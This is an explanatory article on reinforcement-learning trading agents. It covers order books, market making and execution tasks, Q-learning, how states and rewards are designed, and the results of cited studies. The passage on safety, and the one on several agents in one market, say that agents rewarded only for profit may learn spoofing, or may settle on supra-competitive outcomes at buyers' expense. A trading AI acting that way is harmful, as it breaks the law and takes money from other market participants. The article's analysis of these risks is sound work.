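# Reinforcement learning agents in financial markets: how their states and rewards are designed, and whether the learned trading policies are safe to deploy

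## Order books, trading tasks and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In financial markets, the agent's actions are orders to buy and sell, and its reward is usually a measure of the money it makes or saves. Most such agents learn in a simulated market, where mistakes lose no real money. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), reinforcement learning was first used for market making, one of the two tasks described below, in 2001, and most of the work on that use has appeared since 2018.

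*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) cites estimates that automated systems already account for more than 60% of the volume on some very active markets. With a learned trading policy, nobody writes the trading rules by hand. The firm chooses what the agent observes, what it is rewarded for and which market it trains in, and then has to test the policy to find out how it trades.

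### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets run on a limit order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*. The book is the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell, in order of price and then of time of arrival. Here is an invented one for a share whose price moves in steps of one cent:

| Price (dollars) | Shares waiting to buy | Shares waiting to sell |
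|---|---|---|
| 10.04 | | 500 |
| 10.03 | | 300 |
| 10.02 | | 200 |
| 10.00 | 300 | |
| 9.99 | 400 | |
| 9.98 | 600 | |

Suppose the highest buy price waiting in an order book (the bid) is 10.00 and the lowest sell price (the ask) is 10.02. The gap between them, the spread, is two cents, and their average, the mid-price, is 10.01. Depth is the number of shares waiting at a price, so if 200 shares are for sale at 10.02, the depth at the ask is 200.

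Suppose a trader sends a market order (an order to trade immediately) to buy 400 shares. It takes all 200 shares offered at 10.02 and 200 of the 300 offered at 10.03. The trader pays 4,010 dollars, or 10.025 a share, which is 1.5 cents above the initial mid-price. The best ask is now 10.03, the spread has widened to three cents and the mid-price has risen to 10.015.

This price change caused by a trade is called price impact. Temporary impact is the part that affects only the trade's own price. If sellers quickly put new offers at 10.02, the mid-price falls back and the trade has no lasting effect. But other traders may take the purchase as a sign that the share is worth more and raise their own prices. The part of that rise that lasts is permanent impact, which makes every later purchase more expensive, including the same trader's.

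In the original book, a more patient trader who wants 100 shares could send a limit order, an offer to buy at 10.00 or better, which would join the queue behind the 300 shares already there. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains that most exchanges apply price-time priority, meaning that the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest does. If someone then sends a market order to sell 350 shares, the first 300 go to the older orders and the patient trader gets 50, at two cents less than the ask. The trader's remaining 50 shares are now at the front of the queue. An offer to buy at 10.01 would have gone ahead of all the orders at 10.00, but at a cent more per share. If the price had risen instead, the order at 10.00 might never have traded.

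Gould and colleagues point out that market orders and limit orders differ only in whether they are matched immediately on arrival. A "limit" order to buy at 10.02 would count as a market order if someone was already offering to sell at that price or lower, because it would trade at once.

### Market making and execution

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the gap between the two prices. If it buys 100 shares at 10.00 dollars and sells 100 at 10.02, it makes two dollars. It can lose money when only one side trades. If it buys the 100 shares and the mid-price drops to 9.90 before it sells them, they are worth ten dollars less than it paid, which wipes out the gain from five completed pairs of trades. The shares it holds are its inventory. It can also owe shares, in which case a price rise hurts it. Bad luck is only part of the risk, since people who sell to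 a market maker just before a fall may well have had information it lacked.

Spooner and Savani gave their market-making agent ten actions. Nine were pairs of buy and sell quotes at various distances from the mid-price, some lopsided to attract more trade on one side. The tenth was a market order to get rid of inventory.

An execution agent must buy or sell a fixed quantity within a fixed time at the best price it can get. Its inventory is what it still has to trade. A fund selling a large holding would get a much lower price if it used a single market order, for the reason the 400-share purchase showed, so the fund or its broker splits the order into slices. The agent decides how large each slice should be.

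The usual measure of success is implementation shortfall, the difference between the value of an order at the starting price and the cash obtained. If a fund starts selling 1,000 shares when the price is 10.00 dollars and receives 9,875 dollars in total, the shortfall is 10,000 − 9,875 = 125 dollars.

Most of the theory of execution, and many of the experiments with learning agents, rest on a price model from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. For a seller, in its simplest linear form, it takes two lines:

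Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − κnₖ + σ√τ ξₖ

Pₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − a nₖ/τ

S is the mid-price, P is the price the seller receives, nₖ is the number of shares it sells in slice k, and τ is the length of a slice. The term with ξₖ is random noise with average zero, and σ sets its size. The first line includes permanent impact, with each share sold lowering the mid-price by κ from then on. The second line includes temporary impact, which lowers the price the seller receives by an amount that depends on how fast it sells, but does not affect the next mid-price.

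Take 1,000 shares, a starting price of 10.00, κ = 0.0001, a = 0.0002 and slices of length one, and leave out the noise for the moment. An agent that sells 500 shares in the first slice receives 10.00 − 0.10 = 9.90 each. The mid-price drops by 0.05 to 9.95. In the second slice the other 500 shares fetch 9.85 each. The cash comes to 4,950 + 4,925 = 9,875, which is the shortfall of 125 from the example above; 100 of it is temporary impact and 25 permanent. With noise of σ = 0.05 put back, other equal-slice schedules compare as follows:

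| Schedule | Expected shortfall (dollars) | Standard deviation (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one slice | 200 | 0 |
| Two equal slices | 125 | 25 |
| Ten equal slices | 65 | 84 |

Selling slowly costs less on average but is riskier, because the price has longer to move while the agent still holds shares. An agent that aims only to minimise average cost should use all the available time and sell the same quantity in each time slice, a schedule known as TWAP (time-weighted average price). A risk-averse agent should sell faster at the beginning. Almgren and Chriss formalise this trade-off by minimising the expected shortfall plus a constant times the shortfall's variance, where a larger constant means more aversion to risk.

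In Almgren and Chriss's solution, the trader can work out the whole schedule before the first trade, because price moves in the model are independent and past prices don't help predict later moves. A learning agent can therefore improve on the schedule only by using things the model leaves out, such as predictable price moves or depth that varies over the day. They examined predictable moves and found that the gain from using them was small and did not grow with order size. They had more doubt about their assumption that temporary impact is linear, which they made for convenience.

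### Learning from reward

The standard mathematical form for a task of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, p(s′, r | s, a), give the chance that the agent lands in state s′ with reward r after it takes action a in state s. A state is a description of the situation that is enough to predict what follows from each action. A trading agent seldom gets that much; what it is actually shown, the observation, may be less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

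r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An execution task ends at a fixed time, so γ can simply be 1. If the reward in each slice is the cash received minus the value of those shares at the starting price, the rewards add up to minus the implementation shortfall, and maximising one minimises the other. For a market maker the right reward is less obvious.

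A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Given the action values of the best policy, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to estimate those values from experience alone. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

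Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the step size. The bracket is the reward the agent received, plus its estimate of the best it can do from the new state, minus the total it previously expected.

Suppose an execution agent has 1,000 shares and three slices left, in the price model above without noise. It sells 500 at 9.90, so its reward is 4,950 − 5,000 = −50. It now has 500 shares and two slices. Its table of estimates gives −80 for selling all 500 next and −60 for selling 250, so the maximum is −60. Its old estimate for the action it has just taken was −130. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1 the new estimate is

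−130 + 0.1 × [−50 − 60 + 130] = −128.

The correct value here is about −106. The estimate reaches it after many more visits, as the estimates for the later slices also improve. In an environment with fixed rules, Q-learning is certain to converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. To keep trying every action, learning agents sometimes choose one at random, even when another has the best estimate.

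A table soon becomes unworkable when the state includes prices, depths and times. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. *Double Deep Q-Learning for Optimal Execution* (2018) notes that the network can interpolate between states and actions and needs less storage. The "double" refers to a second set of estimates. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high by chance, so one set is used to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. Actor-critic methods train two components together, an actor that chooses actions directly and a critic that estimates how good they are. Some of these methods suit continuous actions, such as setting an exact price or quantity.

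### Several learners in one market

All of this assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, which is not the case when another agent in the same market is also learning. If two execution agents sell the same share, the mid-price falls by κ times the sum of their sales, so the price one agent faces in the second slice depends on how much the other sold in the first. When one agent changes its policy, the transition probabilities that the other has been learning also change, and the convergence guarantee for Q-learning no longer applies.

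The problem is now a game, so an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. The usual reference point is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The outcome at that equilibrium is the Nash benchmark.

Let each of the two agents have 1,000 shares to sell in two slices, with the same κ and a as before and no noise. The table gives one agent's shortfall in dollars, depending on how both divide their sales:

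| | Other sells 500, then 500 | Other sells 600, then 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sells 500, then 500 | 150 | 155 |
| Agent sells 600, then 400 | 148 | 152 |

Each seller does better by selling early, whatever the other does, because it sells shares before the other's permanent impact lowers the price. When both sell 600 shares first, neither can do better by dividing its shares differently, so 152 is the Nash benchmark. Both would be better off with even schedules, at 150. An outcome is called supra-competitive when all the competing agents do better than at the Nash benchmark. The money the sellers save comes from whoever buys their shares.

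Koulouris and Campajola (2026) warn in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* that the benchmark is easy to get wrong. It depends on whether an agent's temporary impact comes only from its own sales, as in the table, or from both agents' sales. In the second case, the equilibrium sale in the first slice drops from 600 shares to about 556. An experimenter who trained agents in one version and judged them by the benchmark for the other could mistake competitive behavior for cooperation, or fail to detect cooperation.

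Learning agents are not guaranteed to reach the Nash benchmark. In *ABIDES-MARL*, a simulated order book for several learning agents, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) call the result equilibrium-like when the policies stop changing much, but do not claim that the agents reach the benchmark. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), all ten separately trained pairs of sellers settled on costs below the Nash benchmark but above those of the even schedule.

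### Three senses of safety

Whether a learned policy is safe to deploy depends on whose safety is meant. The firm that runs it wants losses to stay within what it can bear, even in conditions that were absent from training. A market-making agent trained on calm months may never have held inventory through a crash.

The policy must also stay within the law, and a profitable policy can break the law even if nobody intended it to. Spoofing, for example, is misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. If an agent is rewarded only for profit, its reward does not discourage spoofing when spoofing is profitable.

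Finally, market prices should remain orderly when the policy trades alongside many others. A firm can only partly test for this, because the outcome depends on what its competitors deploy. For example, if a thousand agents each sell when the price falls, they may together use up every waiting offer to buy, even if each stays within its own firm's loss limit.

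## State: what the agent is shown and when it is enough

To count as a state, a description of the market must have the Markov property, which requires that at every step t

p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state, aₜ the action and rₜ₊₁ the reward that follows. Given the current state and action, knowing what happened earlier cannot improve the forecast.

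A trading agent receives an observation, oₜ, and the equation may fail with oₜ in place of sₜ. Nevmyvaka (2005), in *Normative Approach to Market Microstructure Analysis*, notes that theoretical models of trading rely on quantities nobody can observe, such as other traders' risk preferences and inventories. Trading is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a full state exists but the agent must act without seeing all of it.

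### Two ways an order book falls short

Suppose a market maker sees only the order book. That is not enough, because the right quotes depend on what it already holds. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple inventory rule as one of their benchmarks. With M lots to place (a lot is the smallest quantity the exchange accepts) and an inventory of Q lots, somewhere between −M and M, the rule posts at the best prices

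M/2 × (1 − Q/M) lots to buy and M/2 × (1 + Q/M) lots to sell.

With M = 20 and no inventory, the market maker offers to buy ten lots and sell ten. If it already holds ten lots, it offers to buy five and sell fifteen, and if it is short ten lots, it offers to buy fifteen and sell five. The order book can be identical in all three cases, so an agent that isn't given its inventory as an input would have to quote the same way in each.

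Adding inventory to the state doesn't fix everything, because two different histories can end in the same order book. Cheridito and Weiss's simulated market contains traders who respond to past order imbalance. Imbalance is the volume waiting to buy minus the volume waiting to sell, divided by the total, with orders near the best prices counting more. These traders keep a running average of imbalance, weighted toward recent values. They send market orders at a rate proportional to the size of that average, buying when it is positive and selling when it is negative.

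Suppose the book is balanced now, but buyers outweighed sellers for the last few minutes and the running average is 0.4. These buyers will keep sending market orders, and the price will probably rise. If sellers had outweighed buyers, the average would be −0.4 and the price would probably fall. An agent that sees only the current book and its own inventory cannot tell whether to expect a rise or a fall.

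In principle, designers can always fix an insufficient state by using the entire history of observations and actions instead. But no full history occurs twice, so the agent could never learn from a second visit to the same state. Designers therefore look for a summary that is short enough to recur but still contains the information the agent needs to act.

A missing input does damage only if it would have changed the agent's action. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?*, prove a lower bound on the damage. Suppose two stocks produce the same observations a fraction ρ of the time, and for each of those observations, every action is at least Δ worse than the best one on at least one of the stocks. Then any policy's expected losses on the two stocks add up to at least Δρ. If ρ is 30% and Δ is 2 cents a share, the losses add up to at least 0.6 cents a share.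 If one action is best on both stocks, confusing them causes no loss, so an observation can be good enough to trade on even if it is too poor to predict the future.

### The inputs and what they are for

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) divides the agent's inputs into private variables, which only the agent knows, and market variables, which anyone can compute from the order book and recent trades. Some variables of each kind describe the past instead of the present.

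| Input | What a policy can do with it | What it confuses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Favour trades that reduce a holding | Holding 1,000 shares and owing 1,000 |
| Time left | Wait for a better price early, hurry near the end | Ten minutes to go and ten seconds |
| Place in the queue | Keep an order that is about to trade | First in line and last |
| Spread | Judge what it saves by waiting | A gap of one cent and a gap of twenty |
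| Depth | Fit its order to the shares on offer | A book that can absorb the order and one that cannot |
| Imbalance | Anticipate the next price move | Pressure to buy and pressure to sell |
| Volatility | Quote further from the mid-price in a fast market | A calm hour and a crash |
| Recent order flow | Step back while others are selling heavily | A wave of selling that is starting and one that is over |
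| Own past actions | Allow for its own price impact | A price change it caused and one that news caused |

Queue position matters because an agent that cancels the order at the front of a queue to improve its price by a cent gives up a trade that was about to happen. It is easy to overlook, since a trader can see the total at each price without knowing who is ahead of whom. Spooner and Savani's market maker observes how far its quotes are from the mid-price but not its place in the queue, even though the simulator estimates that place to decide when the quotes trade.

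Remembering its past actions can help an agent interpret the market. The 400-share purchase in the previous section left the spread at three cents. An agent that remembers making the purchase can wait a moment for sellers to fill the gap. Without that memory, it might conclude that sellers had withdrawn because of news. Memory of past actions can also support cooperation between agents, which a later section discusses.

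How an agent should use a history input depends on how long it will hold the shares. Kearns and Nevmyvaka (2013), in *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure and High Frequency Trading*, trained simple buy-or-sell policies on 2008 data for 19 stocks and tested them on 2009 data. Recent price moves tended to continue over periods of up to a few seconds, so a recent rise was a reason to buy. Over periods from dozens of seconds to several minutes, they tended to reverse, so a rise was a reason to sell. Over half an hour or more, none of the order-book inputs predicted whether the price would rise or fall.

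### How much the private variables achieve

Nevmyvaka and colleagues ran the first large test of reinforcement learning for execution, using a year and a half of order-by-order records for Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA shares traded on Nasdaq. The agent had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares in two or eight minutes. At each decision it chose a new price for a single limit order covering all its remaining shares, and when time ran out it traded the rest at whatever price was available in the order book. The benchmark was a limit order at the best fixed price, left unchanged until the deadline.

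Their smallest state had two variables, time left and inventory, each rounded to four or eight levels. Even so, the learned policies cut trading costs by 27% to 36% relative to the benchmark. They then added market variables and measured the further reduction:

| Added to time and inventory | Further cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Spread | 7.97% |
| Cost of trading the rest immediately | 4.26% |
| Purchases minus sales over the last 15 seconds | 2.81% |
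| Imbalance at the best prices | 0.13% |
| Spread and immediate cost | 8.69% |
| Spread, immediate cost and recent trades | 12.85% |

The gains from spread and immediate cost overlap. Their separate gains add up to 12.23%, but using both together brings only 8.69%, presumably because a wide spread makes immediate trading more expensive.

Imbalance is an exception because it predicted trading costs, but the cheapest action was the same at every level of imbalance. Leaving it out of the state is therefore harmless, at least for an agent that only chooses where to place one order. A market maker that decides separately how much to offer on each side might well benefit from seeing it.

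To get more out of the records, Nevmyvaka and colleagues assumed during training that the agent's orders had no effect on the market variables. The algorithm could then try every combination of time left, inventory and action at each recorded moment, working backwards from the deadline. In testing, they included the effect of the agent's orders on the book, though the traders in the records could not respond to them. They called their variables only an "observed state" and acknowledged that they were treating a partially observable market as if the agent could see all of it. They checked this simplification by measuring the agent's trading costs on six months of data it had not trained on.

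### When time and inventory are enough

There is a theoretical reason why the private variables go so far. Cheridito and colleagues, who built the ABIDES-MARL simulator, prove that a single buyer in a market with fixed rules can choose its orders from time and inventory alone. In the version they use for their experiments, the price in slice n is

pₙ = pₙ₋₁ + εₙ + λₙ(xₙ + uₙ)

where xₙ is the number of shares the agent buys, uₙ is the random order flow of other traders, εₙ is news and λₙ is the price impact per share. The model fixes λₙ in advance, and the news and the random flow both average zero. The agent has to buy a set quantity, and it minimises its expected cost plus φ times the sum of its squared remaining inventories. As long as every μₙ below is positive, the best order is a share of the inventory Qₙ that it still has to buy:

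xₙ = θₙQₙ, with θₙ = 1 − λₙ/(2μₙ₊₁)

μₙ = λₙ + φ − λₙ²/(4μₙ₊₁)

The calculation starts at the last slice, where the agent buys everything left and μ = λ + φ, and works backwards. With four slices, constant impact and φ = 0, the agent buys a quarter of what remains, then a third, then half, then all of it, so it follows the even schedule of equal purchases. With λ = 2 and φ = 0.5, it splits an order for 1,000 shares into purchases of about 506, 259, 141 and 94.

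The price does not appear in θₙ. If the previous price had been a cent higher, every later price would also be a cent higher. Since the agent must buy the whole quantity, this would add the same cost to every schedule. The agent therefore doesn't need the previous price to decide how much to buy at each step, only to predict what it will pay. Cheridito and colleagues gave a learning agent the time, the previous price and its inventory, and it learned a schedule very close to the one in the theorem.

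The argument requires that price changes be unpredictable. Cheridito and Weiss's simulations suggest how much this matters for market makers, who face no obligation to buy a set quantity but do have an inventory to manage. They ran the inventory rule from the beginning of this section against a rule that always offers equal amounts at the best prices, and against their learning agent. These are the average cash flows per lot, with M = 20:

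| Other traders in the market | Equal quotes | Inventory rule | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.66 |
| Random, and some who follow current imbalance | 2.88 | 1.22 | 5.68 |
| The same, and some who follow past imbalance | 0.73 | −1.44 | 4.99 |

When orders arrive at random, a market maker can get most of the achievable performance by looking only at its inventory. When other traders react to the order book, the same rule does worse than one that ignores inventory. Cheridito and Weiss think this is probably because the rule rebalances just as the price moves against it. Their learning agent, which also sees the book and recent order flow, does much better. But it also has more freedom in where it places orders, so the extra information may not explain the entire gap.

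### When the other agents learn too

Cheridito and colleagues' main experiments add a trader who knows the share's true value, and market makers who choose their quotes after seeing the total order flow. This undermines the theorem in two ways. First, price changes become partly predictable. If a share worth 1,000 cents trades at 700, the informed trader's purchases will probably push the price up, so the other buyer should hurry. At 1,300, it should wait, even with the same time and inventory. Second, the price impact λₙ is no longer fixed, because it now results from the market makers' quotes, and their policies keep changing while they learn.

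Cheridito and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show in general that a short observation is sufficient in this setting. They use one anyway, partly to compare results with the simpler models.

They also took the theorem's formula, gave it an impact path from a standard economic model, and ran the resulting schedule against trained market makers. When those market makers had to follow linear quoting rules, the schedule cost more than trading evenly in all 12 settings. This is mainly evidence against assuming fixed impact, and it doesn't show that more inputs would have solved the problem. In half of those settings the agents could see the whole order book, but a buyer trained alongside the market makers still paid more than the even schedule in every one. The buyer most needed to know how the other agents would respond to it, which the current order book doesn't show.

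### Large states and small ones

An extra input can hurt an agent trained on limited data, as Spooner and Savani's comparison of three state constructions shows, using eight months of data from 2010 on ten European stocks. With unlimited data, the input could never hurt, because the agent could learn to ignore it.

The small state had three variables: the agent's inventory and the distance of each of its two quotes from the mid-price. The full state added six market variables: the spread, the latest mid-price move, imbalance, recent purchases minus sales, volatility, and an index comparing recent price rises with falls. Both used tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the inputs and learns a weight for each cell. The estimated value of a situation is the sum of the weights of the cells it falls in.

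The third construction learned three sets of grids at once, one for the agent's own variables, one for the market's and one for all nine together, and mixed their estimates in the proportions 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The results below are average daily profits in tens of thousands of spreads, on days after the training period:

| State | Stocks with a profit | HSBC | Santander | Vodafone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
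| Agent's variables only | 7 of 10 | −12.5 | 39.6 | 6.7 |
| All nine variables | 0 of 10 | −84.8 | −144.7 | −21.8 |
| Mixture | 7 of 10 | −0.8 | 52.6 | 7.0 |

The agent that used the full state had the most information, but it lost money on every stock. Nine inputs with ten levels each would give a billion combinations, and the training sample covered only about 120 days. An agent using the full state has to relearn in each new market condition that a large inventory is dangerous. An agent using the mixture learns this once, from all the data, because the mixture has a separate grid for the agent's own variables.

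Slow learning only partly explains the full-state agent's poor results, since further training didn't noticeably improve it, and its performance often got worse or diverged. The evidence for the mixture over the small state is weaker. Both were profitable on seven of the ten stocks, but daily profits varied widely (for the small state on Santander, the mean was 39.6 and the standard deviation 256), so that is little evidence of which is better. The mixture did have the smaller standard deviation on six stocks.

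The other risk is overfitting, where a policy learns chance patterns in the training data. In Kearns and Nevmyvaka's price-prediction tests, a single input, the mid-price adjusted for the volumes at the best bid and ask, often did slightly better than all six inputs together. They read this as mild overfitting. But dropping the other five inputs would have been a mistake for two stocks, since using all six did considerably better on one and avoided a significant loss on the other.

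For the execution agents on Nasdaq, by contrast, measuring time and inventory in eight levels instead of four always lowered costs. Those agents had about 45,000 two-minute training episodes per stock and at most a little over a thousand states. How large the state space can be seems to depend mostly on how often each part of it appears in the training data.

### Letting a network build the summary

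Newer designs give a neural network more detailed inputs and let it learn what to keep. Cheridito and Weiss's agent observes the price level, queue position and size of each of its waiting orders. The number of these orders keeps changing, but an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs.

The obvious solution, listing the orders by price and filling the unused slots with zeros, would make the network learn what the same order means separately for each slot. Suppose the agent has one buy order at the best price and one at the third-best, in slots one and two. If it places two more, one at the best price and one at the second-best, the order at the third-best price moves to slot four. That order hasn't changed, but the network now applies different weights to it.

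Cheridito and Weiss avoid this with an encoder for sets. The same small network processes each order, and the encoder averages the results at each price level. The first output always describes the agent's orders at the best price, the second its orders at the next price, and so on, however many orders there are at each level. Averaging loses the total quantity at each level, so Cheridito and Weiss supply it separately. The encoding doesn't depend on the sequence in which the computer stores the orders, but it still reflects their places in the exchange's queue.

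The design is sensible, but the comparison with the simple rules covered the whole agent, so it gives little evidence of how much of the gain came from the encoder.

The encoder summarises the present, while the recurrent network in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang and Xu, 2026) summarises the past by updating an internal memory with every new observation. The paper's simulated orders follow a Hawkes process, in which each trade temporarily makes further trades more likely. In one test market, the order rate on each side starts at 140, rises by 20 after each trade, and loses 30% of its excess over 140 in each step. Trades in three successive steps raise it to 160, then 174, then about 184.

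The policy observes only its inventory and the time over the last 40 steps, not these rates. It can infer some of its trades from changes in inventory, and a run of purchases suggests that more sellers will arrive. But if it buys one unit and sells one unit in the same step, both rates jump while its inventory stays the same, so even a complete history of these observations would not reveal the full state.

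Yang and Xu judged the agents by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes. In all 19 test markets, the recurrent agent beat an agent that received the same 40 observations as a flat list. In the market just described, the recurrent agent scored 24.5 and the other scored 15.1.

The two agents also trained in different markets, and only the recurrent agent's included clustered orders and price impact. Another agent with a flat list trained with both and lost to the recurrent agent in 18 of the 19 markets, but its training conditions were drawn at random, while an adversary chose difficult ones for the recurrent agent. The recurrent agent was also well ahead (14.6 against 8.2) in a market without any clustering, so recognising clusters can't fully explain its lead. The recurrent design may well be better, but no two agents differed only in their memory, so we can't tell from this experiment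 by how much.

### Does a policy need to know which stock it trades?

Firms usually calibrate execution policies separately for each stock, because a queue of 300 shares may clear in a second on one stock and take an hour on another. The stock's identity is therefore a hidden part of the state, which a policy moved to a new stock would lack. Tran and Yu tested whether a few measurements can substitute for the stock's identity.

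The agent has to buy or sell a small quantity of a stock. At each of ten decision points, it can leave its limit order in the queue, move or cancel it, or pay the spread and trade at once. Before each episode, the program calculates the average time between trades, trade size and spread over the previous 30 minutes of trading in that stock. It then expresses times, quantities and prices as multiples of these averages.

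Suppose one stock trades every two seconds in lots of 100 shares, and another every 40 seconds in lots of 50. On the first, an agent with 300 shares ahead of it and one minute left has three average-sized trades ahead and 30 trading intervals left. On the second, an agent with 150 shares ahead and 20 minutes left has the same numbers. Tran and Yu prove that if the stocks are statistically alike in these units, the same policy is best for both.

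The proof also depends on a few quantities that do not rescale to match, most importantly the tick, the smallest price step the exchange allows. US stocks have a tick of one cent, which is the whole spread for some and a small part of it for others. The inputs therefore also include the tick size relative to the spread and to the price movement per trade.

The policy was trained on 954 Nasdaq stocks over five days in 2019 and tested unchanged on stocks outside its training data: 1,964 in 2020–21 and 2,629 in 2025–26. Its costs were within 0.002 spreads per share of the costs of a policy trained on data that included the test stocks. Learning saved about 0.075 spreads per share compared with waiting in the queue until time ran out.

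That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, as Tran and Yu point out. Each test stock made up only about one part in two thousand of the other policy's training data, so having seen it could hardly make a difference. A policy with unscaled inputs, in seconds, shares and cents, showed the same near-tie, even though it cost 0.017 spreads more than one using rescaled inputs. The tests of whether stock-specific information helps are more persuasive. A policy trained on only five days of one stock's data did 0.085 spreads worse on that stock, and extra inputs describing the stock's history brought no improvement. When Tran and Yu rescaled the inputs with a different stock's measurements, costs rose by 0.058 spreads. So the policy needs inputs scaled to the stock, but seems to gain little from any other information about it.

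Rescaling helped less than one might expect from the theory. The loss from unscaled inputs was under a basis point (a hundredth of a percent) of the price, and it vanished once exchange fees were included, because the agent with unscaled inputs left orders waiting in the queue more often and Nasdaq pays traders when such orders are filled. Most of the loss also disappeared when Tran and Yu measured the cost in spreads and supplied the 30-minute averages as ordinary inputs. Rescaling most clearly improved learning speed, as the agent with unscaled inputs needed about ten times as many episodes to reach the same cost.

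The policy also did about as well as locally trained ones on a second exchange, when every episode counted equally, and on 16 cryptocurrency pairs, though the margin of error for the pairs was much wider. But when Tran and Yu trained policies only on stocks with mid-range spreads and tested them on stocks with spreads outside that range, costs rose for every kind of input they tried. A crisis that pushed spreads beyond anything in the training data could also raise a policy's costs, even on a stock it had traded for years.

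All of these tests replayed historical data, and the replay tracked queue positions accurately. When Tran and Yu put a simulated order at a real order's place in the queue, the two began to trade at the same moment in 98.7% of about 119,000 cases. But the recorded traders could not react to the agent, and the replay covered only visible orders on one exchange. In 34% of training episodes, the agent's order was larger than the quantity displayed at the best opposite price, so trading immediately looked more expensive than it would be for a broker with access to several exchanges.

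The task was also limited to small orders, so splitting large ones, where price impact matters most, remains untested. And replay cannot show what would happen to prices if many firms ran the same policy on thousands of stocks, which is much easier when the policy doesn't need separate training for each stock.

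## Reward: what the agent is paid for

The obvious reward for a trading agent is its profit or loss in each step, meaning the change in its cash plus the change in the value of its inventory at the mid-price. For a market maker this splits into two parts:

reward = spread earned + inventory × change in mid-price

The reward has two parts. The first is the spread earned, which is what the agent gains on its trades relative to the mid-price. If it buys 100 shares at $10.00 while the mid-price is $10.01, it earns one dollar. The second is the gain or loss on the shares it already holds or owes. A market maker's business is earning the spread, but a dollar from either part adds the same amount to the reward.

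Suppose a market maker can trade in one of two ways each day. It can quote evenly on both sides, earn one cent on each of 20,000 shares and hold nothing, for a profit of 200 dollars. Or it can buy 1,000 shares in the morning, earning ten dollars from the spread, and keep them. The price moves steadily by 30 cents a day, and in the training data it rose on nine days out of ten.

| Profit (dollars) | Price rises | Price falls | Average in training |
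|---|---|---|---|
| Quote evenly | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Buy and hold | 310 | −290 | 250 |

An agent rewarded for profit will learn to buy and hold if the price rises on most days in its training data. If the price later rises on only half the days, the agent's average profit drops to ten dollars. The learning algorithm still worked correctly, because buying and holding was the best policy for that reward and training data.

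### Dampening the gains on inventory

Spooner and Savani tried to make such bets less attractive by removing part of the gain on inventory. With Ψ for the step's profit, Q for inventory and Δm for the change in mid-price, their asymmetrically dampened reward is

r = Ψ − max(0, ηQΔm)

With η = 0.6, the reward counts 40% of the agent's gains on inventory but all of its losses. In the example, buying and holding now earns a reward of 130 on a rising day and −290 on a falling one, for an average of 88, so quoting evenly is the better policy.

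They also tried a symmetric version, r = Ψ − ηQΔm, which shrinks gains and losses alike and so just makes risk look smaller. The two versions differ even when prices have no trend. If an agent holds 1,000 shares while the price rises by a cent and falls back, its profit is zero. The symmetric rewards are 4 and −4, which cancel. The asymmetric rewards are 4 and −10, which add up to −6. Asymmetric dampening therefore penalizes holding inventory, and the penalty grows with volatility.

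The test used the ten stocks described in the previous section, whose order books Spooner and Savani rebuilt from records of five trading venues. The plain-profit agent is that section's small-state agent, and the other two differ from it only in their reward. These are average daily profits, now with standard deviations, in tens of thousands of spreads:

| Reward | Stocks with a profit | HSBC | Santander | Vodafone |
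|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain profit | 7 of 10 | −12.5 ± 155.3 | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 6.7 ± 37.3 |
| Symmetric, η = 0.6 | 8 of 10 | −11.8 ± 214.2 | 27.4 ± 155.9 | 8.9 ± 93.1 |
| Asymmetric, η = 0.6 | 8 of 10 | 13.9 ± 10.6 | 5.8 ± 13.2 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |

Asymmetric dampening lowered the standard deviation on all ten stocks, but it raised the average profit on only five. On the two Milan-listed stocks, the average profit shrank to about zero. Symmetric dampening raised the standard deviation on nine stocks, as expected if it makes risk look smaller.

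When Spooner and Savani looked more closely at HSBC, they found that the agent switched from large, one-sided positions to small ones near zero as η rose from 0.05 to 0.1. Training also became more stable. The standard deviation of the reward per episode kept growing with no dampening, but shrank with η at 0.1 or more. Spooner and Savani suggest that gains and losses on inventory were so large and variable that they obscured earnings from the spread, which made the value of each action hard to estimate.

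The 2018 dampening term is still one part of newer rewards. Zimmer and Costa (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control*, subtract it from profit and then apply a risk-averse utility function, discussed below. In their literature review, they found that almost all market-making rewards start from profit and subtract a penalty for inventory, for the cost of liquidating it, or for both.

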